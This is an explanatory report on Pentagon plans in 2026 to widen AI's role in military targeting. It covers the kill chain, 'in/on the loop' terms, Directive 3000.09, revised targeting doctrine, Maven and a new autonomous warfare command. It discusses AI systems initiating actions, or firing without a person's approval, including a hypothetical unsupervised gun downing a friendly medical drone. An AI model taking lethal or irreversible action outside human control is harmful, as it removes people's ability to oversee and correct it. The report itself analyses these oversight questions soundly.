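# Pentagon plans to let AI take some military decisions without human approval

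## How a strike is decided and where AI can enter

The United States armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to search images and signals for possible targets, rank them and help staffs plan strikes. Officials say that a person still makes every lethal decision. In 2026 the Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War) moved to expand what AI may do, and its revised targeting doctrine describes future systems that would start an action by themselves while people monitor them. The dispute over those plans is harder to follow because officials, engineers and critics use terms such as "autonomous" and "in the loop" in different senses.

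### From detection to damage report

In military usage, targeting means choosing targets, ranking them and matching a response to each. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60*, the manual that all the services follow, describes two kinds. In deliberate targeting, staffs develop candidates ahead of time and a commander approves a ranked list. Dynamic targeting deals with targets that appear during current operations, usually the present 24 hours, such as a missile launcher that leaves its shelter. The 2018 edition, which the department revised in April 2026, divides dynamic targeting into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Soldiers often call this sequence the kill chain. Planned targets go through it too, mostly to confirm decisions commanders have already made.

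In the **find** step, a sensor picks up something that may matter, and intelligence staff decide whether to mark it for a quick response, pass it to the slower deliberate process, keep looking, discard it, or add it to the no-strike list. Software is useful here because analysts are scarce. Joseph Votel, the retired general who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, favours AI in target selection because his forces were "leaving a lot of information on the floor", as he recalled in Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* (2026).

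In the **fix** step, analysts and sensor operators identify a detected object, locate it as exactly as the weapon requires and determine how long it will stay vulnerable. A program can compare a radar return with a camera image and an intercepted signal, then propose a label for the object. Later steps build on that label, although under the doctrine, crews keep checking the object's identity throughout the engagement.

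During the **track** step, sensors follow the target until someone has judged the result of the strike. The decisions are more about sensors than weapons, such as which aircraft keeps watching and which other task must do without it. If the sensors lose the target, staff will probably have to repeat the fix step, and perhaps the find step. Software routinely follows moving objects from one image to the next.

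The decision to use force is made in the **target** step. Operations staff check the target against the commander's guidance, the law of war, the rules of engagement (the orders on when and how forces may fire) and the lists of protected or restricted places. Military lawyers advise. Planners then work out which weapons could do the job, estimate the harm to civilians and recommend an option, which the commander, or an officer who holds the commander's authority, approves or rejects. Much of this is calculation that programs can do, such as pairing weapons with targets, modelling blast damage and checking that no friendly aircraft is in the way. But under the 2018 manual, where civilians may be hurt, nobody may decide whether to strike "solely through a mechanistic or numeric process". If the expected harm exceeds a set threshold, the case goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President.

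In the **engage** step, a controller sends the order and the chosen unit carries it out, while the controlling headquarters watches for any change that should stop the attack. Software can time the shot and steer the missile on its final run. In the **assess** step, staff use image comparison to help make a first estimate of whether the weapon hit and what it damaged. A confirmed miss can lead straight to a second attack, so mistaking a hit for a miss can cause an unnecessary one.

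The steps can overlap, and they need not involve many people. The Joint Chiefs of Staff noted in 2018 that an armed aircraft with its own sensors may complete all of them alone, with a much shorter approval process. AI makes it possible to do this work for many targets at once. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in a sworn declaration, which Task & Purpose confirmed as authentic, that US forces fighting Iran had used AI to strike 2,000 targets within 96 hours, an average of about one every three minutes. The figure alone doesn't show which steps the software handled or how long a person spent on each target.

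### Advice, delegation and the loop

AI can take part in any of these steps in two ways. In *decision support*, AI finds, sorts, ranks or recommends, and a person decides whether to act. Under *delegated authority*, a system has permission in advance to take an action without a person approving that particular action.

Commanders delegated long before they had AI. For targets that may vanish within minutes, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended in 2018 making as many decisions as possible beforehand and giving the authority to attack to the subordinate command post with the best information. The officer there acts on the commander's stated intent without asking permission. Delegating to a machine extends this practice, but an officer can receive real authority and use judgement about the commander's purpose, while a program applies the criteria and models that people gave it. A Brookings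 glossary (2024), compiled for an unofficial US-Chinese dialogue on military AI, helps explain the difference by distinguishing command, the authority to direct forces, from control, the act of directing them. People or systems often exercise control on a commander's behalf without holding the authority themselves.

The "loop" terms describe where the person stands while the system works:

- With a *human in the loop*, nothing happens until a person approves the specific action.
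- With a *human on the loop*, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it.
- With a *human out of the loop*, the system acts and nobody is in a position to stop it.

If a person in the loop does nothing, no attack happens, but if a person on the loop does nothing, the attack goes ahead. Decision support therefore keeps a person in the loop, while delegated authority puts the person on the loop or out of it.

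David Deptula, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who planned much of the 1991 air campaign against Iraq, told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI supporting the kill chain and AI controlling it. That distinction is useful, but it can apply separately at six or more points in the chain. The same system could have authority to redirect a surveillance drone, only advise on whether to strike, and then steer the missile. Its authority can also change over time. Annett (2026), in *Decision-Based Artificial Intelligence and the Strategic Reordering of Military Power*, treats the loop positions as modes of command that a force should move between as the tempo and the risk of escalation change. Annett, a research fellow at the National Defense University, adds a position called "near the loop", in which people keep shaping the system's thresholds and aims. On that view,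 asking whether a system has a human in the loop makes little sense without also asking at which step and when.

### What counts as an autonomous weapon

Pentagon policy uses different terms. The Department of Defense first issued Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), in 2012 and reissued it in January 2023. A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered an update, as Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) notes in a letter. The 2023 text, still the latest published version, defines three categories.

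A *semi-autonomous weapon system*, once activated, should engage only "individual targets or specific target groups that have been selected by an operator". An *autonomous weapon system*, once an operator activates it, can select and attack targets with no further human input. An *operator-supervised autonomous weapon system* is designed to let operators end an engagement before it does unacceptable damage.

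The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) pairs semi-autonomous weapons with a human in the loop, operator-supervised weapons with a human on the loop, and autonomous weapons with a human out of the loop. These pairings are roughly right, but the directive itself does not use the loop terms. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 reissue, pointed out that the phrase "human in the loop" never appeared in department policy.

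The match fails in several places. First, the directive classes an operator-supervised weapon as a type of autonomous weapon, not as a separate level below it, because it can select and attack a target with no further input. An official who promises a "human on the loop" is therefore describing an autonomous weapon that an operator can stop.

Semi-autonomous weapons can leave the person with less control than "in the loop" implies. They include "fire and forget" missiles, which home in on a target after launch and which the operator may be unable to call back. Software is also allowed to find and identify potential targets, point them out to the operator, rank selected targets and choose when to fire, as long as the operator decides which targets to attack. The operator may select a group instead of a single object. The Department of Defense gives the example of a particular formation of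 enemy tanks, but rules out a general class such as every tank of a certain model.

Even that boundary can be unclear in practice. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (2026) describes a brigade that sends a drone swarm against a tank formation scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. If the drones then hunt for individual tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation, it is unclear whether an operator selected the targets or the drones did.

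A weapon's design also does not determine whether it counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous. Anduril, an American arms company, markets its Altius drone as able to run a whole mission under an operator's supervision, but according to a 2023 interview with its chief executive, an operator makes the final decision on every attack. Just Security concludes that a potentially autonomous weapon is being run as a semi-autonomous one. For the purpose of approval, however, the directive counts a weapon as semi-autonomous only if it has no intended autonomous mode, so a weapon with both modes is treated as autonomous.

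The most important gap concerns what happens before anyone aims a weapon. The directive's definitions depend on who selects the target for a weapon system, and it does not apply to systems that are not weapons. Suppose a program reviews a thousand vehicles and ranks them, staff take the top 20 to a commander, and a pilot bombs the ones the commander approves. A person authorised every strike, and no autonomous weapon was used. Yet the program's ranking determined which 980 vehicles the commander never considered, and quite possibly how the other 20 appeared on the screen. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target or group of targets for engagement, which in ordinary English is very close to what the ranking program does.

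Annett describes this kind of influence as an aim of military AI, which filters information and sequences options to speed up commitment. According to Just Security, this is a growing difficulty for policy. In the war in Iran, AI automated or advised on parts of the kill chain before and after the shot, and the company Scale AI has promoted "agentic warfare", in which AI systems plan and carry out multi-step actions. It is unclear where such systems would fall in the directive's categories, and even a strict rule about weapons might not apply to them.

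### One drone, three arrangements

A simple example shows what changes as a person has less part in the decision to fire. Suppose radar at an air base detects a small drone three kilometres away, flying towards the base at 30 metres a second, so it will arrive in 100 seconds. The commander has already issued rules of engagement that define a hostile drone, and the crew has switched on a defensive gun that covers a set sector of sky during set hours.

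*AI advises.* The software classifies the object as an attack drone, plots its course and recommends firing. An operator looks at the camera picture and approves or refuses. If the operator is looking elsewhere for those 100 seconds, the gun does not fire and the drone gets through. People make every decision, including whether to shoot at this drone. The directive would class the gun as semi-autonomous.

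*AI fires unless stopped.* The software does the same analysis and then starts a ten-second countdown. The operator no longer approves each shot and can only veto it, so the gun fires if the operator isn't paying attention. This makes the gun an operator-supervised autonomous weapon. If the drone belongs to a friendly unit, the operator has ten seconds to notice. If 20 drones come at once, an operator who wants to check them all within the 100 seconds has five seconds for each.

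*AI fires unsupervised.* Nobody is at the console, so no one can even veto a shot. Human control rests entirely on choices made beforehand: the rules of engagement, the types of object the software may attack, the decision to activate the gun, the sector and the hours. The directive requires the gun to keep to a time and an area that match its commander's intentions, and to break off or ask for further input if it cannot. Suppose the commander's definition of a hostile drone is loose enough to include a courier drone carrying blood to the base hospital. If the AI only advised, an operator could notice the mistake and refuse to fire, but the unsupervised gun shoots the drone down.

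For decades, some air defence weapons have been able to fire unless a person stops them. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that US Navy ships have carried since 1980, can detect, track and fire at an incoming missile by itself while the crew stands by to halt it. The Army's Patriot missile batteries, in service since the 1980s, also have an automatic mode that operators can override. Both have this capability because a fast missile may leave a crew only seconds to respond. The Department of Defense exempts such systems from the special senior review that other autonomous weapons need, but only when they are supervised, defend bases, vehicles or vessels against sudden or massed attacks, and target only equipment. An unsupervised gun at the air base would not be exempt.

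Weapons that work without supervision exist too. The Israeli Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars by itself from the early 1990s, according to Just Security, and Ukrainian intelligence has described a Russian drone, the V2U, that reportedly selects and attacks targets without an operator. These cases, like the Phalanx, show that delegated force is technically possible and in some forms decades old, but they are weaker evidence about newer uses. The Phalanx defends its own ship against objects that are plainly coming at it. A system that picks out trucks on a distant road may also have a human on the loop, but it has to tell military trucks from civilian ones, and no incoming missile requires a quick decision.

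### Delegation without a shot

Most decisions in a military operation kill nobody directly, and many of them are easier to hand over. Software could move a surveillance drone to a better position, assign aircraft to missions, switch a jammer to a new frequency or reroute fuel when a bridge is down. A bad choice may waste time or lose equipment, but people can often reverse it. The directive partly reflects this difference. It does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapons, and it exempts autonomous weapons from senior review if they use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, which would include at least some jamming. A statement that the Pentagon will let AI act without human approval therefore means little unless it specifies the action, since it could refer to rerouting fuel trucks or to firing missiles.

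The two groups of decisions affect each other. An aircraft assigned to one target is not available for another, and a jammed radio may be the one a unit would have used to report civilians nearby. The effect is clearest with sensors. If software diverts the only drone watching a suspected launcher, it has used no force, but the staff lose track of the launcher. They must then find and identify it again, perhaps with less time, before anyone can properly approve a strike.

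## What the Pentagon has planned

The plan that goes furthest towards letting AI start a military action is in the revised edition of *Joint Publication 3-60*. The Pentagon approved the new text in April 2026 without announcing it. Katrina Manson of Bloomberg, which had seen internal documents, made it public on 25 June. The Pentagon's other AI plans mostly concern analysis, planning and buying drones. For several of them, officials have set a deadline but have not listed the decisions that software may take.

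### What the revised targeting doctrine foresees

In the new text, the Joint Staff, the headquarters that oversees doctrine for all the services, describes today's systems as having a "human in the loop" and looks ahead to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". Both phrases come from the Bloomberg report, and Wondrasek (2026) repeats them in *Who Is Accountable When AI Picks the Target?*. The Joint Staff wants this change to "increase the tempo of operations" by shortening the time between detecting a target and firing at it.

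The word "actions" could cover very different steps. If AI detects that a missile launcher has left its shelter, it might send a drone for a closer look, add the launcher to the staff's list of candidate targets, or begin a countdown to an attack that an officer can stop. In all three cases AI has initiated an action and a person is monitoring, but only in the last has the decision to use force moved from the person to the machine. *USA : le Pentagone révise sa doctrine de ciblage militaire* (Amoussou, 2026) gives the fullest account of the Bloomberg report. It describes AI starting certain steps of the targeting process while a human official supervises, which also fits all three cases.

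"Monitoring" also means less than some retellings suggest. Sputnik's *媒体：五角大楼允许AI在未来军事目标选择中发挥更大作用* (2026), a short item from the Russian state news agency, translates the phrase into Chinese as AI initiating actions "under human control". But a person can monitor a system without controlling it, for example by watching a screen with no time to intervene. The English phrase means only that somebody is watching, and it doesn't establish that they can veto an action or set a minimum time for doing so.

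Other accounts go further than the quoted words. Wondrasek, who writes for a software company's blog, concludes that the doctrine "moves the human from initiating strikes to monitoring AI-initiated ones" and gives commanders a veto. The phrases he quotes mention neither strikes nor a veto. In his next sentence, the commander supervises AI-generated target *recommendations*, which is decision support. Part of his description comes from Craig Douglas Albert, who wrote about the change in War on the Rocks, a website on military affairs. Albert's examples of monitoring include noticing that civilians have suddenly gathered around a target. This sensibly describes what a supervisor would need to do, but Albert is an outside expert, and the manual is not known to require it.

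Sputnik also reports a more radical claim, that US forces may have to start using fully autonomous systems because of the speed of future wars and the progress of America's adversaries in AI. Amoussou's longer account does not include this claim, and Sputnik, a Russian state outlet, has reasons to present American plans as alarming. The claim therefore needs better support before it can be treated as part of the doctrine.

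According to Wondrasek, the Joint Staff also acknowledges in the text that AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and cautions against "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight", but offers no ethical guidelines for resolving those dilemmas. The warning about over-reliance applies even if AI never starts an action, because a commander who approves every item on a machine's list without checking it relies on the machine as heavily as one who lets it act alone.

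A Joint Staff representative told Bloomberg that the revision came from several years of work and drew on lessons from a range of operations. According to Amoussou, the representative also said that it took account of advances in AI. A defence official told Bloomberg that the AI tools the Pentagon uses do not select and strike targets autonomously, and that military leaders keep control of each engagement. The official was describing current tools, while the disputed passage concerns later systems, so the official's statement and the passage can both be accurate. The denial is therefore not evidence of what the department will allow in five years.

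### Why foreseeing is not authorising

Joint doctrine does not give any machine permission to act. On their *Joint Publications Operations Series* page, the Joint Chiefs of Staff describe doctrine as "official advice" and add that "the judgment of the commander is paramount in all situations", wording they adopted in January 2019. A commander can depart from doctrine but cannot cite it as clearance for a new weapon, which has to satisfy the department's separate policy on autonomy, Directive 3000.09.

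The rules for writing doctrine also separate present practice from forecasts. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Development and Revision Process*, a manual issued in November 2025, bases doctrine on "extant capabilities", best practice and lessons from operations and exercises. The manual introduced "futures chapters" and appendices for possible future developments. A passage about the evolution from today's systems to ones in which AI acts first fits that format closely. If the passage is in such a chapter, the Joint Staff has labelled it as a forecast, but Bloomberg's phrase alone does not show where in the text it appears.

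Forecasts in doctrine still matter, because many offices have to agree on them. For a full revision, a lead organisation drafts the text, and the services, the regional commands and the National Guard Bureau comment on it. Reviewers can lodge a "critical" objection if a passage might violate the law of war or lead to friendly fire. A working group then settles objections by consensus or by vote, and members can take unresolved disputes as high as the Joint Chiefs. Before April, reviewers probably had the chance to object to the sentence about AI initiating actions, so it is unlikely to reflect only one person's view.

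However, final approval comes from a fairly low level for such a consequential subject. *Joint Publication 3-60* is a "core" manual, a category below "capstone" and "keystone" manuals. The head of the Joint Staff directorate that sponsors a core manual approves it, and the Joint Staff's director for joint force development signs it. Neither the Secretary of Defense nor the President has to sign it, and Congress does not have to vote on it. The April approval therefore does not amount to a government decision to let AI start strikes.

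Doctrine affects practice mainly through training. Commanders choose the tasks their units must prepare for from a single approved list, and every task on it cites a joint publication as its main source. A change to the targeting manual can therefore affect exercises and readiness reports. But the Joint Chiefs of Staff also tie those tasks to existing capabilities, so units can't practise using a system that initiates actions until someone builds and fields one.

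The revision as a whole is unlikely to have been a response to the war with Iran, which started in late February, or to the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reportedly killed 120 children. Wondrasek points out that the revision's material on reducing civilian harm appeared only weeks after the Pentagon announced an investigation into the strike. But the Joint Staff has mentioned several years' work, and the 2025 manual allows a nominal 300 days for a full revision, including 90 for writing the draft. At that pace, work on a text approved in April 2026 would have begun around the middle of 2025, and the draft would have been finished before the war started. Editors could still have added a passage late.

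### Restricted, and probably not classified

News reports have called the doctrine secret, internal or unpublished, which mean different things. Joint publications can be unclassified, "controlled unclassified" or classified. Controlled unclassified publications contain sensitive material that only certain readers may see. Classified ones are legally secret, and disclosing them without authorisation can be a crime. The Joint Chiefs of Staff tell writers to put any classified material in a separate appendix whenever possible, so that the rest can go on the military's ordinary network.

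In March 2025, the targeting manual, *Joint Publication 3-60*, was restricted but apparently not classified. The best available clue is the Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Doctrine Hierarchy*, a chart dated 25 March 2025, which gives no web link for publications that have classified appendices or for controlled ones kept only on the secret network. The chart does link to the manual, but only holders of a Defense Department access card can open the link. Such restriction is routine, since the full list of joint publications requires the same card. Anyone can read the 2018 edition because the department placed a copy in its Freedom of Information Act reading room.

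That chart is a year older than the revision, and the Joint Staff could have added a classified appendix since. But the new edition, like the old one, is most likely an unpublished document that a very large number of service members and officials can open. "Unpublished" is therefore a safer description than "classified", which goes beyond the evidence. Either way, outsiders cannot check a quoted phrase in context. This is a problem for oversight and explains why so much of the argument is about eight words.

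### The January 2026 strategy and its seven projects

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth issued the department's AI strategy on 9 January 2026 in a memorandum titled *Artificial Intelligence Strategy for the Department of War*. While the doctrine describes a possible future, the memorandum names seven "pace-setting projects", each with a leader who is responsible for its progress. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), highlights Hegseth's call to adopt AI at "wartime speed".

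Three of the projects are for warfighting. *Swarm Forge* pairs combat units with technology companies to try out new ways of fighting with and against AI. *Agent Network* develops AI agents, which carry out multi-step tasks, to manage battles and support decisions. *Ender's Foundry* builds simulations in which forces can rehearse against an opponent that also has AI.

Two more projects are for intelligence. *Open Arsenal* is meant to reduce the time needed to turn technical intelligence about an enemy's equipment into a weapon that can defeat it. *Project Grant* applies AI to deterrence, so that planners can vary the pressure on an adversary and judge the result. The last two projects are for the whole department: *GenAI.mil* gives staff access to commercial language models, and *Enterprise Agents* builds agents for administrative work.

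Most of these plans have little to do with letting AI decide when to use force. A program that drafts a contract or runs a war game does not make military decisions, even if no one approves each step. Swarm Forge may come closer, because it is hard to control each drone in a swarm individually, but it is a program of experiments and does not commit the department to any particular level of autonomy.

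Agent Network is the project most relevant to the question. Officials say it makes no targeting or strike decisions. But in his memorandum, Hegseth describes its scope as "from campaign planning to kill chain execution", and the kill chain includes the engage step. Both statements can be true if agents prepare plans, match available aircraft to approved targets and pass along orders while officers make the choices. Even then, the agents could influence which targets reach the commander, as any ranking program does. The officials' assurance would be more informative if they listed what an agent may do without asking.

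This concern extends beyond agents. ARI argues that the most urgent issue is the spread of modern AI into many more kinds of operations than earlier automated systems covered, more than autonomy itself. ARI is campaigning for legislation, so it has an interest in making the issue seem urgent. But its argument fits the January strategy well, because six of the seven projects could fully succeed without producing any weapon that meets the directive's definition of autonomous.

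In March 2026, for example, a defence official described how the military might rank targets using a generative AI system, one that answers in ordinary language as a chatbot does. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Pentagon nears use of untested AI in life-and-death war targeting decisions* (2026), which reposts the original news story, staff might give a list of possible targets to a system that the Pentagon is fielding for classified work and ask it which to strike first. People would vet its answer, so the system would support their decisions throughout. The official was describing a possible use, not announcing a programme.

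### Maven becomes a permanent programme

The Maven Smart System is much further along than anything in the January strategy except GenAI.mil. Palantir, a US data-analysis company, builds the software, which gathers intelligence from many sources, shows it on a digital map and helps staffs find targets and plan strikes. It grew out of Project Maven, a Pentagon effort to have AI analyse drone footage. Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) describes a memo, obtained by Bloomberg in March 2026, in which Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg set out to make Maven a "program of record". Every combatant command, the headquarters that run operations in a region or a field such as space, already used Maven.

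A program of record has managers, requirements and a place in the department's long-term budget and acquisition plans. An experiment, by contrast, can end when its sponsor moves on or the year's money runs out. Feinberg wrote that the change would provide "the stable funding and resourcing necessary" to develop Maven and put it into use. He also wanted AI-enabled decisions at the centre of the department's effort to link the sensors that find targets with the units that shoot at them. None of this changes who may approve a strike, but it makes Maven harder to remove and gives staffs a reason to build their procedures around it.

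Maven's capacity has also grown. Manson, who has written a book on the subject, told GZERO Media (2026) that more than 179 data feeds flow into the system. It could process about 1,000 targets a day before engineers added large language models, including Anthropic's Claude, and 5,000 a day afterwards, or one every 17 seconds. Manson places the gain mainly in the find and fix steps, which come before anyone authorises an attack. US forces hit 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours against Iran, or 500 a day, which is a tenth of the number Maven can process.

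Officials still describe all this as advice. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Central Command said its forces use AI tools to manage large amounts of data quickly. The military maintains that commanders make every final decision, and Feinberg's memo, as Bloomberg describes it, does not contradict this.

Thunderforge, another decision-support project, is for planning rather than choosing individual targets. The department launched it in March 2025 to combine intelligence with data from battlefield sensors so that commanders can compare courses of action sooner. Amoussou reports that commanders keep final authority over the use of weapons. Thunderforge influences decisions earlier than Maven does, because the plan a commander picks determines which targets the staff will look for.

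Independent researchers have suggested that the same methods would help with less dramatic work. *Beyond Targeting*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, examines ammunition resupply for Army artillery and missile units, and the cycle by which planners assign aircraft to missions. Deliberate planning of a day's sorties takes 72 hours under a decades-old timetable, and the researchers think decision-support software could let planners rethink that schedule with fewer staff and without losing human judgement. These are proposals, not Pentagon commitments, but they show that software that prepares decisions can greatly increase speed, so a faster tempo does not by itself require AI that initiates attacks.

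### From a drone office to a drone command

The department uses the word "autonomous" most freely in its plans for drones, where it also reveals least about who will decide what. In 2025 the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, which works within US Special Operations Command, took over from Replicator, a programme begun in 2023 to field thousands of cheap uncrewed systems within two years. Replicator's main problem was quantity, but large numbers create a second problem, because the military does not have a trained pilot for every drone it would like to fly.

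In January 2026 the group and the Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon's office for buying commercial technology, offered $100 million in prizes for software to address that second problem, which they called an "orchestrator". A commander would tell it in plain language what to achieve, when and within what limits, and the software would turn the order into tasks for a mixed group of uncrewed vehicles. If an officer ordered 30 drones to watch a river crossing until dawn and keep clear of a village, nobody would approve each turn, handover or change of sensor. The officer would have delegated hundreds of small decisions. The software could also assign a drone to attack if the drone was armed and the permissions allowed it, but an orchestrator built only for surveillance would be useful too.

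On 30 September 2026, in a speech at the Marine Corps base at Quantico, Hegseth proposed a much larger change, an Autonomous Warfare Command to speed the adoption of robotic and autonomous systems across all the services. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) describes it as a way to bring scattered drone efforts under one headquarters led by an officer of four-star rank, the highest in peacetime. Those efforts presumably include the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group.

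The team creating the command is called Project Agincourt. Hegseth named it after the battle of 1415, in which an outnumbered English army with longbows beat French forces in heavy armour. He compared the longbow to cheap, mass-produced drones that can defeat expensive weapons. The project's chief executive is Owen West, a Marine veteran and former Goldman Sachs energy trader who took leave from his post as director of the Defense Innovation Unit. Its chief operating officer is Max Strasiser, a Navy SEAL who previously led the development of uncrewed systems for a special warfare unit. Both report directly to Hegseth.

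West and Strasiser set out the timetable in a one-page memo of 30 November. They aim for "initial operational capability", the point at which an organisation can do its job in a basic form, by 1 October 2027. They set three earlier deadlines:

- By 4 December 2026, the team was to send guidance to the forces and direct the services on career fields for robotics specialists.
- By 31 December, it is to confer with Congress on the command's proposed powers, including powers to buy equipment.
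- By 7 January 2027, the department is to send President Trump its nominee for commander.

Congress matters because Hegseth wants the Autonomous Warfare Command to have "service-like authorities". Normally, the Army, Navy and other services recruit and train people and buy their equipment, and the combatant commands use those forces in operations. Special Operations Command is a partial exception because the law lets it buy some of its own equipment. The new command would be another exception, and Vincent reports that establishing it requires authorisation in law and other major reforms. If Congress does not act, West and Strasiser wrote, the defence secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary". This would let work continue, but Hegseth can delegate only powers he already has, so a command created this way might be considerably weaker than the one he announced.

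The memo also includes the command's approved mission, which is to lead the department in autonomous warfare by working with industry to "rapidly build and sustain scalable, cost-effective unmanned capabilities". Another aim is "winning the cost exchange", which means making an enemy spend more on defence, or lose more, than the attack cost. The mission statement is about numbers, price and speed of supply. "Unmanned" means only that nobody is aboard. A person can fly an unmanned drone by remote control from launch to impact and approve everything it does, so the command could in principle buy only drones of this kind, despite having "autonomous" in its title.

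The command will probably let software handle more of each mission, because it must field very large numbers of drones cheaply and keep them working when an enemy jams their radio links. Its creation is better evidence of where pressure to delegate will come from than of any decision to delegate. The command will probably start work under a new version of Directive 3000.09, which the June presidential memorandum ordered rewritten.

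The department also renamed its Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office in November. The office supplies data, software and technical standards to many of these projects, but the new name does not in itself change what any system may do.

### The plans side by side

The status column shows where each item stood in early December 2026. "Foreseen" means that officials or doctrine writers have described a possibility but have not announced a system to carry it out.

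| Plan | Decision concerned | Does AI advise or act? | Status | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future systems in the revised targeting doctrine | Unspecified actions in the targeting process | Acts, while people monitor | Foreseen | Wondrasek and Amoussou, both relaying Bloomberg |
| Maven Smart System | Which targets to examine and how to strike them | Advises | Fielded, with permanent funding planned | Bloomberg Government |
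| Generative AI for ranking targets | Which targets to strike first | Advises, and people vet the answer | Foreseen | Genetic Literacy Project |
| Thunderforge | Which campaign plan to choose | Advises | Funded | Amoussou |
| Agent Network | Battle management and planning | Advises on force, according to officials; its other permissions are unspecified | Announced | Hegseth's January 2026 strategy |
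| Swarm Forge | How units fight with AI and against it | Unspecified | Announced | Hegseth's January 2026 strategy |
| GenAI.mil | Office and staff work | Advises | Fielded | Hegseth's January 2026 strategy |
| Drone orchestrator | Which drone does which task under a commander's order | Acts on movement and tasks; authority over weapons is unspecified | Funded through prizes | Defense Innovation Unit's January 2026 prize challenge |
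| Autonomous Warfare Command | How to buy, supply and integrate uncrewed systems | Unspecified | Announced, with initial capability due by 1 October 2027 | Vincent |

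## The limits the Pentagon has stated

Some of the limits on these plans are much more binding than others. Congress has passed reporting requirements, President Trump has signed a memorandum, and officials have given assurances in hearings and interviews. The Pentagon's own directive on autonomous weapons, Directive 3000.09, is the most detailed of the limits, and officials and journalists often misdescribe it.

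### No ban, and no human in the loop

The directive neither bans autonomous weapons nor requires a person to approve every attack. One section explains how a service can win approval for a weapon that selects and attacks targets without further human input. Many people believe the directive contains such a ban or requirement, and the mistake occurs even inside the Pentagon. NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a defence official as stating in June 2026 that, under the directive, "a human operator has always been in the loop" when forces use autonomous capabilities, but no passage in the directive supports this.

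Michael Horowitz, the official who oversaw the directive's 2023 revision, told reporters before its release that the directive "does not prohibit the development of any particular weapon system", Breaking Defense reported. Its requirement for human judgement does not mean a human must be in the loop, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026). A person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself.

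Just Security suggests that, on a natural reading, the US military does not currently authorise any offensive, fully autonomous weapon, though it adds that the Pentagon has never stated this directly. The directive's text supports a weaker conclusion, because senior officials can authorise such a weapon and are not required to announce it. At least one reported project, Whiplash, which aims to build autonomous armed jet skis, could eventually need their approval.

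The directive binds every part of the department, including the military services and the combatant commands, but it is an internal order and sets no penalties of its own. Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary of defense, approved the 2023 text, and the current secretary or deputy can replace it without a vote in Congress.

### Why the standard is flexible

The directive's central rule is that autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Engineers meet this requirement by giving people the information and controls they need. A separate clause requires anyone who authorises, directs or operates such a weapon to do so "with appropriate care" and in line with the law of war, applicable treaties, safety rules and the rules of engagement.

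The judgement may come well before the attack. For example, a commander might study a stretch of sea, establish that the only ships there are enemy warships, and launch a missile that will search for one. The commander has exercised judgement about how, when, where and why to use the weapon, even though nobody chose the ship it hits.

US officials chose the word "appropriate" because they did not want a single level of human involvement for all weapons. In a 2018 white paper that the Congressional Research Service quotes, the government called the word "a flexible term" and argued that the right level can differ between weapons, types of warfare and functions of the same weapon. The US mission to the United Nations defended the vagueness on similar grounds in 2016.

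The department has a sound practical reason for keeping the standard flexible. A rule that a person must approve each shot would make a ship's last-second missile defences useless, while a rule loose enough for those defences would be dangerous for a drone that hunts trucks near a village. A flexible standard allows the department to demand more human involvement for the drone. But the directive does not require this, because it sets no minimum for any kind of weapon, such as a number of seconds for a decision or a type of target that always needs a person's approval. An outsider would therefore find it very hard to show that the department had broken the standard. Just Security considers the rival phrase "meaningful human control" equally ambiguous, though it sounds firmer.

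### Senior review, twice

Unless it is exempt, an autonomous weapon needs approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary of defense for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it both times. The third official is the under secretary for research and engineering before development and the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment before fielding. The ordinary rules for buying weapons also apply.

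Before development, the officials must verify that the design leaves room for human judgement, that the weapon will keep to the intended time and area, and that its way of choosing targets accounts for the risk to people and objects that are not targets. They also look for protection against failure and tampering, a plan for testing, a plan to follow the department's ethical principles for AI, and a preliminary legal review.

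Before a service can field the weapon, testers must have assessed it under realistic conditions, including an enemy's countermeasures, and shown that engineers can reprogram it fast enough to correct unintended behaviour. Operators must have adequate training and controls they can easily understand. The service also needs a way to detect changes in the weapon's surroundings, data or use that could cause a failure. Lawyers must have completed their review.

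A service must obtain both approvals again if it changes a system's algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures so that they "substantially differ" from the approved version. New software that lets a radar-hunting drone attack trucks would clearly require new approvals. A monthly update that makes the drone slightly better at recognising the same radars is harder to classify.

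The timing of the reviews leaves room for experiments. Formal development begins at a decision point called Milestone B in major programmes, and after the preliminary design review in others. Fielding means operational use, as opposed to "testing, exercises, or experiments". In its early stages, a project such as Swarm Forge could therefore test autonomous attacks on a test range without senior approval. A prototype drone would still need a review before a unit used it in combat, because the Department of Defense counts the operational use of prototypes as fielding.

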